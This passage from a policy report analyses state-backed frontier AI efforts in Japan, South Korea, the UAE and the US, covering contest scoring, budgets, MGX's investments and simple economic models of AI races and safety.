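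NEDO's terms make such open discrimination difficult, because NEDO owns the rights and wants broad access for Japanese companies, but they do less to prevent less visible advantages. Shareholders may hear about new models early, and engineers on loan will take what they learn back to their employers. Shareholders can also influence what Noetra works on first. Three of them, DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak, make machine tools and would gain more from a model suited to metal cutting than from one suited to care homes. METI and NEDO could counter this by including tasks from care homes and small manufacturers in the annual reviews.

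SoftBank has a further conflict of interest because it is a leading shareholder in Noetra and also plans to supply infrastructure. It could gain more from a generous supply contract than it would lose as a part-owner, particularly since NEDO would be paying. The programme's cost rules, published with NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカル AIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業に関する特別約款(探求枠用)* (2026), normally limit overheads to 10 percent and subcontracting to less than half of the contract. They also allow Noetra to charge the contract price when it uses another company's computers, and that price could include a profit for SoftBank. Open bidding for this work would make an inflated price less likely.

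Noetra also needs data from its shareholders, many of which compete with one another. If FANUC contributes data on how its robots handle difficult parts, the shared model may become more useful to Yaskawa too. Each company therefore has a reason to hold back its most valuable data and use it only to adapt its own copy of the model. That would protect its trade secrets, but Noetra would lose much of the industrial data that is supposed to give it an advantage over Google and NVIDIA.

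## South Korea: from a national model contest to a frontier programme

Unlike Japan, which gathered its companies into one firm, South Korea made its companies compete. In June 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest to build a national AI model, in which teams received public computing resources and were regularly eliminated. In autumn 2026, before the contest had a winner, the ministry announced a second, much larger programme to build a frontier model.

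The contest's goal was a model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The comparison is with models from the previous six months, so the target changes as new ones are released. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had 92 percent of Claude Fable 5.2's index score in December 2026, would narrowly miss it.

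### The eliminations

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Contest starts with teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI |
| January 2026 | Ministry cuts Naver Cloud and NC AI, then reopens one place |
| Early 2026 | Motif Technologies, a startup, takes that place |
| August 2026 | Ministry cuts Motif |
| Mid-February 2027 | Ministry due to choose the final two |
| End of 2027 | Support for the final two ends |

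Naver Cloud lost its place in the contest after reusing a trained component of Alibaba's Qwen, which broke the rule on independence. Critics objected when the ministry then changed the rules to let in another team.

Each team had about 768 NVIDIA B200 chips in the first half of 2026. The three remaining teams have about 1,000 each for the second half. Renting those for six months would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026). The two finalists are due to have 1,000 chips each throughout 2027.

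The EU also ran a contest, but it awarded its computing time to a single winner before any training began. South Korea's method gives the ministry trained models to compare, and the losing teams keep what they have learned. But it also spreads scarce chips over several teams, some of which the ministry then drops.

### How Motif lost with the best benchmark score

In August 2026, the ministry awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user evaluations. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 were for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international combined score, and 15 were for tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a Korean public body.

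Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 37 for Upstage's model, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that this ranked it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. The ministry still eliminated Motif, and published the detailed scores after the company objected. 장, 김 and 이 (2026), in *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*, give totals of 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif.

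The table compares Motif with the average of the other three teams, worked out from the published figures.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Motif | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 24.6 | 21.8 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| Users | 25 | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 69.8 |

Motif lost mainly because of the user evaluations. If the ministry had kept the same ratio of expert to user points, benchmarks would have had to count for about 62 points for Motif to match the others' average.

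Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif complained the formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points. But the index is scored out of 100 and counted for 25 points, so any simple conversion would divide the lead by four. Motif had a better case when it asked how the experts had scored the models and whether users knew which company's model they were testing. Knowing could have favoured SK Telecom and LG, which are household names in Korea, unlike Motif. An employee of one rival team agreed that outsiders could not tell how the ministry had chosen the experts or what they had marked.

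Scores from 185 members of the public counted for 10 of the 25 user points. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said those scores did not change the outcome.

Rivals also suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the index. AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data aimed at models' weak spots, had announced that it was Motif's only data partner. Motif replied that its work with AfterQuery was meant to improve the model's performance as an agent. Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation, and the ministry did not count the suspicion against Motif. The ministry dismissed Motif's objection in September (김, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*).

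### What the scoring rewarded

The ministry wanted a model that Koreans would use, made by a company that could sell it. It praised SK Telecom for large commercial deployments and Upstage for connecting its model to the web portal Daum and working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. It had also raised the weight of usability in the expert assessment from 10 points to 15, with the teams' agreement.

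This is a sensible choice if the aim is to put pressure on OpenAI's prices in Korea, since a model needs customers to take sales from OpenAI. However, it favours companies that already have customers over startups with small research staffs, because a telecom operator can offer even a mediocre model to millions of subscribers. SK Telecom would probably have had that advantage without public money, which could have done more for a developer with a good model and no way to distribute it.

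The contest is also an odd way to look for a model that performs at 95 percent of the frontier. The ministry cut the team closest to that target, and within weeks it was planning a separate programme for frontier performance.

### A second programme after Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Ryu says the announcement led the ministry to ask whether the contest was still the right approach. In an interview with 이 (2026), *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*, he said that companies and experts consulted up to mid-June agreed that the competition had changed and that the contest was too small to respond. They also thought the state should concentrate its chips instead of dividing them.

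Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that he had proposed the new programme. His two reasons were cybersecurity threats and the problems facing humanity that earlier AI could not solve. He also expects the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it to widen.

The government plans to invest about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), with development starting in March 2027. The September budget proposal, described by 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, divides it as follows:

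| Purpose | Billion won |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation | 3,850 |
| About 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data | 800 |
| Training specialists | 25 |

The programme would have ten times as many chips as a contest finalist, though only about a third as many as Noetra plans to install in Japan. The data budget comes to about $590 per million tokens, almost 60 times the price of generating the same amount of text with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That price makes sense only for material that a model can't produce well, such as records of how engineers or doctors solve difficult problems.

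Ryu called parity with the richest American companies unrealistic. The 4.7 trillion won of public money would cover about 25 days of computing at OpenAI's planned rate of spending for 2026. Ryu thinks that this sum and a similar amount of private money could produce a model close to China's best open ones. That target seems affordable, because the public money alone is about 16 times what Z.ai spent on research computing in the year that Denain and Wu studied, though Chinese developers have probably raised their spending since.

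Reaching this target would do less for cybersecurity than Bae's argument suggests. Attackers and defenders can already download the best Chinese models, and a Korean model of the same quality would match those but not Mythos. It would help most in agencies that refuse to run Chinese software on sensitive systems, especially if the US government again cut off access to an American model.

Its effect on prices would be similarly narrow, since most Korean companies can already use the Chinese models for free.

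### Who would own the frontier developer

The state plans to buy shares instead of giving a grant, so that the public can share in any profit (Nam, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 2026). One option is a special purpose company, a new firm set up only for this project. Single companies and consortia may also apply (凤凰网, *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型*, 2026). The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment. Ryu said in October that the ministry had not yet seriously considered whether to allow foreign investors.

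The ministry first considered giving the programme to the contest's two finalists. Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry dropped this idea because handing more than 10,000 chips to chosen companies would look like favouritism, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, still objected. He put the total at 16 trillion won, with 11 trillion from private investors, and warned that a company with so much capital could gain a monopoly. He also feared that the government would press companies to contribute.

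The state's control of the company depends on how much private investors contribute. If they match the public money, the state could own half. If they put in 11 trillion won, it would own about 30 percent and the other shareholders could outvote it. In either case, a state that expects dividends has less reason to want low prices, which weakens the pressure on foreign rivals.

Eleven trillion won of private money could also come out of the investors' other AI projects, so whether it would be additional spending, in the sense used for Noetra, depends on who invests. In October, 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies still could not tell what they would gain by joining.

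The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and specialists to start building a top-tier model, as 박 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*. This is probably the sum in the September proposal, whose items add up to 4.675 trillion won. The ministry had promised to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose where to invest as early as February 2027. Bae had left the legal form open in October, and the budget did not settle it.

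### Whether the contest still has a purpose

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the contest is worth continuing because he expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model once it exists. He made these comments to Lee (2026) for *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the contest was also meant to produce a frontier model, and he wants the government to avoid paying twice for the same data. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon was harsher, writing that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, so what was missing was a strategy.

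Bae answers that industry doesn't always need a huge model. A factory may care more about cost, speed, security and specialist knowledge. Bae is right, but this doesn't show that the smaller model needs its own training programme. Developers often make small models by distilling large ones, so the frontier company could supply both. The contest's models will be useful in the meantime, and they give the country a fallback if the frontier programme fails or runs late.

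The ministry plans to let the two finalists choose between joining the frontier programme and adapting their models to particular industries. It may also give them some preference in the frontier selection. But applications for the frontier programme were due to open in December, two months before the finalists are known. One of the contest's expert judges said this was bound to confuse the companies (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). A team that expects to lose in February may be tempted to put its best engineers on its application to the larger frontier programme.

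### A subsidised chatbot for the public

South Korea is also funding something close to a public option. Under its "AI for All" scheme, consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will offer everyone a general chatbot and specialised agents that run on Korean models. The ministry asked for 250 billion won for 2027 and expects this to cover about 2,000 rented chips, enough for 10 million users a day.

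That is about $19 a year for each daily user, less than one month of a typical paid chatbot subscription. It would also reach about a fifth of the population, so it could take many casual users from ChatGPT.

Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, fears that public chatbots could take business from private firms. In 김 (2026), *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, he urges the state to buy Korean commercial services instead of building its own, so that startups can show other customers a sales record. The scheme partly follows his advice, because private companies will run it. But the three companies leading it are among those that least need a first customer, and a startup selling a general chatbot to Koreans would have to compete with their subsidised ones.

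### How much one more racer speeds up the race

South Korea's frontier programme is the clearest case so far of a state deciding to join the AI race. The ministry planned spending on a different scale in response to a private company's new model. There is no public sign that Anthropic, OpenAI or a Chinese developer has sped up in response to the plan.

A simple model shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose three leading developers are racing towards a milestone such as an AI system that can do most of an AI researcher's job. Each has a rate of 0.2 a year, meaning its chance of success in any short period is 0.2 times the period's length in years. Their combined rate is 0.6 a year, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/0.6 years, or 20 months.

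A distant follower with a rate of 0.02 raises the total to 0.62 and shortens the wait to 19.4 months. A fourth developer equal to the leaders raises it to 0.8 and shortens the wait to 15 months. The follower has about a 3 percent chance of finishing first, and the fourth developer has a 25 percent chance.

This leaves out the leaders' reaction, which depends on how they pay for research. Suppose the winner's prize is worth $24 billion, future money loses value at 10 percent a year, and working at rate x costs 50x² billion dollars a year until someone wins. A developer's expected profit is then

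(24x − 50x²)/(0.1 + total rate of all racers).

With three equal developers, each does best by choosing x = 0.2, which costs $2 billion a year. A new rival raises the chance that someone else will win soon. This makes holding back to save money less attractive, so the leaders speed up.

If developers instead pay the whole cost at the start, as they largely do for data centers, a new rival makes the investment less likely to pay off, so the leaders buy less and slow down. The last column of the table assumes a one-off cost of $50x² billion and a prize of $19.6 billion, which again makes 0.2 the best choice for three equal developers.

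| Expected wait in months | Leaders don't react | Leaders pay as they go | Leaders pay up front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leaders | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Plus a distant follower | 19.4 | 19.2 | 19.5 |
| Plus an equal fourth racer | 15.0 | 14.3 | 16.4 |

A distant follower makes little difference in any column. South Korea aims to match models that are about three months behind the frontier, so it looks much more like the follower than the fourth leader. Even 0.02 may be too high, because every racer in the model has some chance of immediate success, while a real follower usually has to repeat the leaders' earlier steps.

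The programme could matter more through what it publishes. If the leaders adopted a Korean technique that raised each of their rates by 5 percent, the wait would fall by about a month, more than it would from the programme's own work. Other governments might also respond to a Korean success. It could help Japan's ministry argue for a larger budget, for example, and several such followers would have a larger combined effect.

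### A public firm in an innovation race

Delbono and Denicolò (1993) studied whether a public firm would make such a race better or worse. *Regulating Innovative Activity* compares a patent race between two private firms with one between a private firm and a public firm that maximises welfare. In their model, the winner takes the whole prize, and the private firms tend to spend too much. The public firm can reduce this waste by investing less.

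A private firm counts the whole prize as its gain from winning, even if its rival would have made the same discovery a few months later. Society gains only by having the discovery those few months earlier. A public firm takes this into account and doesn't spend heavily just to be first.

The pay-as-you-go example shows how large the difference can be. The last column adds up all the racers' expected gains minus their costs, assuming society values the discovery at exactly the winner's $24 billion.

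| Racers | Public firm's rate | Each private firm's rate | Expected wait | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two private | – | 0.181 | 33 months | $11.7 billion |
| One public, one private | 0.117 | 0.172 | 41 months | $12.3 billion |
| Three private | – | 0.200 | 20 months | $12.0 billion |
| One public, three private | 0.113 | 0.206 | 16 months | $12.7 billion |

Replacing a private firm with a public one slows the race, and the remaining private firm also slows down. If the public firm is added instead, the race speeds up, even though the public firm is more restrained than the others. Total value still rises, because each firm's costs climb steeply with its own pace, so spreading the work over more laboratories costs less. This measure leaves out any harm from arriving sooner.

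South Korea is adding another competitor to the frontier AI race, and it has no reason to count American or Chinese profits as a benefit. A government that values a discovery only if its own firm makes it has the same incentives as a private developer and would race just as hard. South Korea would show more restraint only to the extent that Koreans also benefit when a foreign firm wins, for instance through cheap access to the result.

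The finding also depends on how much of a discovery's value goes to the winner. If much of the benefit goes to others, private firms may spend too little, and a public firm that maximises welfare should speed up the race. This is a common argument for public research on diseases that mainly affect the poor. It fits frontier AI less well, because investors are already supplying enormous sums.

### More teams and safety

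Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) study accidents instead of wasted spending in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

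A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing. Suppose everyone knows how capable everyone else is, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than s − d. It prefers to lose safely if

s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ d/e.

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as d/e, up to a maximum of 1. It can be careful unless its lead is small and its rivals are hostile.

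With more teams, someone is more likely to be close behind. The table applies this rule to teams whose capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capability 1, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| Maximum capability 4, enmity 1 | 23% | 32% | 39% |
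| Maximum capability 4, enmity 0.5 | 12% | 17% | 22% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, but the direction is the same in every row. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams also raise the danger when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Extra teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. The winner is then likely to be a very capable team, and such teams take more care because they expect to win anyway.

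They also find that teams can become more dangerous as they learn more about one another. By publishing rankings, a contest like South Korea's could therefore increase the danger, although its teams are too far from the frontier for this to matter much yet.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger depends only on the gap between the top two. A Korean developer in fifth or tenth place would therefore leave the danger unchanged, but one that came close to the leader would raise it. A successful frontier programme would eventually try to get that close.

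In this simplified model, one team wins everything, no regulator intervenes, and a team cannot learn from a rival's accident. Safety work always slows a team down, although in practice some of it also makes products more reliable and easier to sell. If customers or governments punish careless developers before the race ends, the pressure to cut corners will be weaker than the table suggests.

### Whether the Korean programmes require more safety

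A government can attach conditions to its money that private investors would not, such as requiring a developer to always take full precautions. In the Armstrong model, a publicly funded team that trails the leader under this rule would add no danger, because it couldn't overtake by cutting precautions and the leader would have no reason to lower its own safety in response.

The contest contains only a weak version of this. The NIA tests, worth 15 of the 100 points in August, covered safety as well as Korean-language ability. The ministry also praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. But safety counted only towards the total score and had no required minimum, so a team could make up for poor safety results with more users or better mathematics results.

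The ministry has announced funding, chips and dates for the frontier programme, but no safety conditions. Ryu and Bae spoke in October about performance, fairness between companies and private investment. The Korea Development Bank's review concerns finance. The selection criteria could still require outside testing before release, or let the state withhold chips from a developer that fails a test.

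South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires public and private developers alike to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips would provide about 88 million GPU-hours in a year. At the speed of the older Swiss machine, that would be 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, and Vera Rubin chips are much faster, so a long training run could easily pass the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their own safety policies, which they can change, so on current plans the public programme would be no more constrained than they are.

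A Korean model meant to match China's open ones might also be released for download. If it were good enough at finding software flaws to serve Bae's security aims, anyone who downloaded it could remove its safeguards and use it for attacks. The ministry could keep such a model private and release a weaker version, but Korean companies would then have less reason to choose the weaker version over the free Chinese models.

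## United Arab Emirates: a state that builds models and invests in AI companies

Abu Dhabi, the largest of the UAE's seven emirates, already owns shares in foreign AI developers, while South Korea plans to buy shares in a national one. MGX, a state-linked investment company in Abu Dhabi, has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Two public institutions in the emirate also develop their own models. If those models took many customers from the three American companies, Abu Dhabi would lose money as a shareholder.

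### The Falcon and K2 models

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council, develops the Falcon models. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) develops the K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi series.

| Model | Developer | Released | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon H1R | TII | 5 January 2026 | 7 billion parameters |
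| K2 Think V2 | MBZUAI | 27 January 2026 | 70 billion parameters |
| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI | 3 September 2026 | Six versions, one small enough for a watch |
| Falcon-Emirati | TII | October 2026 | 7 billion parameters |

TII presented Falcon H1R as a small open model that could outperform larger ones, according to Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026). It scored 88.1 percent on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics exam for American high-school students. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R* adds that it beat larger models from Microsoft, Alibaba and NVIDIA. The AIME score is good for a model this small, but the exam questions had been public for almost two years.

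Earlier Falcon models were well behind the frontier. When TII released Falcon 2 11B in May 2024, it ranked 33rd of the 61 models that Epoch AI tracked. It scores 110 on Epoch AI's capability index, where the best model scores 167, according to Epoch AI's *Falcon 2 11B*. Falcon 180B, a much larger model from September 2023, scores only 112.

K2 Think V2 is the same size as the larger Apertus model and equally open. MBZUAI developed it with Abu Dhabi's G42 and the American chip maker Cerebras (MBZUAI, 2026). The European Open Source AI Index lists its weights, data and training code as available, and its licence as Apache 2.0. *K2 Think V2* (MBZUAI, 2026) compares the model with small and medium-sized open models, which is a fair comparison, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters.

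Combs (2026) reports in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* that the university released K2 Horizon as the world's largest family of fully open models. It published the training data and code along with the models, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). Researchers can learn a lot from the data and code, even if the release puts little pressure on commercial prices.

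TII may have a better chance with the local dialect because Emirati Arabic, like Romansh, has too few speakers to attract much commercial effort. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced a model for the dialect, and Aletihad describes the model as trained to understand Emirati vocabulary, idioms and cultural context.

### Computing and the spending figures

G42 supplies much of the computing power for the country's AI plans. Its cloud company, Core42, provides infrastructure for the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, a $3.54 billion service for government departments and regulated industries. The American company Oracle operates the service. CNAS lists the cloud as operational, with more than 4,000 NVIDIA chips.

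Those figures work out to almost $900,000 per chip, about three times what South Korea plans to pay for each of its newer chips. The budget therefore probably also covers many years of software and services, or chips that have yet to arrive.

The UAE and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the disclosed national totals, which have the same problem. CNAS warns that these totals mix announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent. A country that announces early and builds slowly would rank too high. The index also covers only domestic computing, models and data, so it leaves out Abu Dhabi's shares in American developers.

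### MGX's stakes in frontier developers

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). G42 and Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, launched MGX in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi.

The table lists MGX's main confirmed investments in frontier developers since 2025. Most of the dates come from Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), and most of the amounts come from Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). The Abu Dhabi Media Office announced the 2025 investment.

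| Date | Developer | Total raised by all investors | Company valuation | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | – | $300 billion | Investor |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | – | Investor |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | Co-leader |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | Co-leader |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | Investor |
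| November 2026 | Anthropic | $81 billion (public offering) | – | Buyer |

MGX has not published how much it paid in each round. The only public indication is from February, when Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported talks about "hundreds of millions of dollars". MGX's investment in xAI became a stake in SpaceX when the two companies merged. In October 2026, a group of UAE funds including MGX was discussing investing up to $10 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes that round as unsettled.

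Anthropic shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. At that price, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion and was one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). The gain alone equals about 2 percent of Anthropic's May valuation, so MGX probably owns a few percent of the company at most. Some of the gain may belong to international investors, because MGX's $49 billion fund includes their money.

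Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on moral and national security grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Semafor reports that MGX sees little conflict in backing three rivals because it regards them as distinct businesses, with OpenAI strongest among consumers and Anthropic among companies. That argument has limits, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell programming tools to the same customers.

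### How ownership weakens a public competitor

A state that owns part of its foreign rivals has less reason to undercut them. In the earlier example with two foreign firms, each has a unit cost of 10, and the public firm's is 25. Suppose the state now owns a share s of the foreign firms' profits, and they sell X units in total.

When the public firm sells one more unit, the price falls by 1 on each of those X units. Domestic buyers save X, but the state loses sX in profit, so the country gains (1 − s)X. The public firm therefore expands until the price is below its own cost by that amount:

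P = 25 − (1 − s)X.

Each foreign firm still sells P − 10 units, so X = 2(P − 10). Substituting this gives

P = (45 − 20s)/(3 − 2s).

| State's share of foreign profits | Price | Units sold by foreign firms | Domestic welfare with public firm | Domestic welfare without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 2,862.5 | 1,800 |
| 5% | 15.2 | 10.3 | 2,868.5 | 1,890 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 15.0 | 2,953.1 | 2,700 |
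| 100% | 25.0 | 30.0 | 3,262.5 | 3,600 |

If the state fully owns the rival firms, the price is the same as if they were domestic, because the state then counts all their profits. The public firm still keeps the price well below 40, the price without public entry. But the larger the state's stake in the rivals, the less it gains from running the public firm. The public firm raises domestic welfare by 1,062.5 before training costs if the state has no stake, but by only 253.1 if it owns half. Above a stake of about 67 percent, the country would do better to close the public firm.

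The welfare figures do not include what the state paid for its shares. A buyer who pays full value gets no windfall from future profits, since the price already includes them. MGX did well because Anthropic's value rose after it invested. But once the state owns the shares, a lower price for AI costs it money no matter what it paid.

### Small stakes and foreign customers

Abu Dhabi's actual stakes are too small to matter much in this example, where a 3 percent stake would give a price of 15.1. MGX also cannot tell Anthropic what to charge. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely.

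More seriously, the example includes only domestic customers, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell mostly outside the UAE. Suppose Emirati customers account for 0.5 percent of Anthropic's sales, and the state owns 2 percent of the company. If Anthropic cut its prices by $1 billion a year worldwide, Emirati customers would save $5 million and the state would lose $20 million of profit, ignoring any extra sales. A country gains more from high prices than from low ones whenever its share of the company is larger than its share of the company's sales.

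A chatbot available only in the UAE would hardly affect Anthropic's worldwide profits, but a strong free model that anyone could download might reduce them everywhere. Abu Dhabi's open releases would therefore do the most damage to its investments if the models ever caught up with the frontier. There is no sign that MGX's holdings have held back TII or MBZUAI, and both had released models before MGX made its largest investments.

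Owning shares in an AI company doesn't protect a country from losing access to the company's models either. The American order that cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 covered Emiratis even though MGX was a shareholder in the model's developer. This is a good reason for a government to have its own models as well as shares.

### Whether the money speeds up the race

An investor can add to the race for capability without training models, but MGX's money does so only if the developers could not have raised it elsewhere. Anthropic's public offering attracted orders for nearly seven times the available shares, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News. If MGX had not invested, other investors would probably have bought the shares it bought at about the same price, so the additionality of its money, in the sense used for Noetra, is close to zero.

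Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as showing that, even before the offering, the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, so it will need much more money, but it had plenty of willing investors that autumn.

Data centres could make more difference, because chips, power and sites are scarcer than money. Kruppa and Gardizy report in *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers* that MGX was due to become the largest shareholder in Aligned Data Centers, a big American operator, after a $40 billion sale. Aletihad reports that MGX's investment in Khazna, an Emirati data-centre company, also supports the construction of Stargate UAE, an Abu Dhabi computing project for OpenAI.

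MGX, Mistral and the public investment bank Bpifrance plan to develop up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France, with priority for Mistral. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the full plan would cost more than $100 billion. If the partners build it, they might do more for competition than any K2 model has, because Mistral, a smaller developer, would have the computing it needs to challenge the other companies MGX has invested in.

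### A 5 percent stake for the US government

In early July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed giving the US government about 5 percent of the company. According to Morin (2026), who writes a newsletter on corporate risk, the shares would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays every resident a dividend from oil revenue. Other leading American developers would contribute similar shares.

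A 5 percent stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, and would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation under discussion in October. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take a 50 percent stake through a one-time tax paid in stock.

In mid-July, the OpenAI proposal was still in early conversations, with no agreed terms. Any deal would probably need an act of Congress. According to Reuters, at least one of the other developers had not discussed a stake with the administration. OpenAI has since postponed its stock-market listing to 2027 at the earliest.

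Donated shares would give the public some of the profits without changing what customers pay. In the example with two domestic firms and no public competitor, the price is 40 and the firms earn 1,800 between them, so a 5 percent stake would pay the government 90. Adding a public firm with a unit cost of 25 would lower the price to 25, but it would also reduce total welfare and cut the government's dividend to 22.5.

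A stake is therefore the cheaper way to share profits, since nobody has to train a second-rate model. It doesn't help someone who can't afford the first-rate one, unless the dividend covers the price. It also isn't nationalisation, because private owners would keep 95 percent.

The US government would have a weaker financial reason than Abu Dhabi to favour high prices. Suppose Americans made up 40 percent of OpenAI's customers and the government owned 5 percent of the company. A worldwide price cut of $1 billion would save American customers $400 million and cost the fund $50 million. Politicians might still give the fund's loss more weight, because voters notice a smaller dividend cheque more easily than a slightly cheaper subscription.

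### What a government gains and risks as a shareholder

The simplest argument for a government stake is revenue. AI may concentrate wealth among a few owners while many other people lose work, and a public fund would share part of the gains without anyone having to predict which jobs would disappear. Norway and Alaska have managed public funds for decades. But donated shares are worth only what they later earn, and many investors already consider the price of OpenAI's shares high. As Schneier and Sanders argue, taxes could raise the money without tying it to particular companies.

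Supporters also expect a shareholder to know more about a company and have more standing to question it. On safety, this argument seems weak, because ordinary shareholders see accounts, not the test results of unreleased models. The US government did not have to buy shares to get such access. A voluntary arrangement from June 2026 already lets it ask for those results and examine new models for up to 30 days before release.

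A shareholder's influence depends on the kind of share it holds. The US government's "golden share" in US Steel lets it veto certain decisions, whereas a holder of 5 percent of OpenAI's ordinary shares could easily be outvoted. A golden share with a veto over unsafe releases could benefit the public more than a much larger stake without that veto, even if it never paid a dividend.

However, the government would profit from companies it is supposed to restrain. It reviews their models before release and buys their products, and delaying a dangerous model could reduce the value of its own fund. Morin compares it to a referee with money on one team. The *Financial Times* report gives this worry some support, since people familiar with the talks said one purpose of OpenAI's offer was to "address political blowback". Companies that declined to give shares might also fear harsher reviews or fewer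 contracts.

Morin considers several safeguards, including non-voting shares, an independent fund manager and a barrier between the fund and the agencies that review models. These would reduce the conflict, but they would remove most of the information and influence that supporters want. A government has to choose between a passive fund, which is mainly a source of revenue, and an active stake, which gives it some control but makes its regulatory decisions harder to trust.

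Some critics of the present system would accept that risk. AI companies already influence governments through lobbying, contracts and officials who move between the two, and much of this influence is hard to see. A public shareholding appears in published accounts, and Congress could sell it. That is a reasonable argument for disclosing a stake, but companies would still lobby the government after it became a shareholder.

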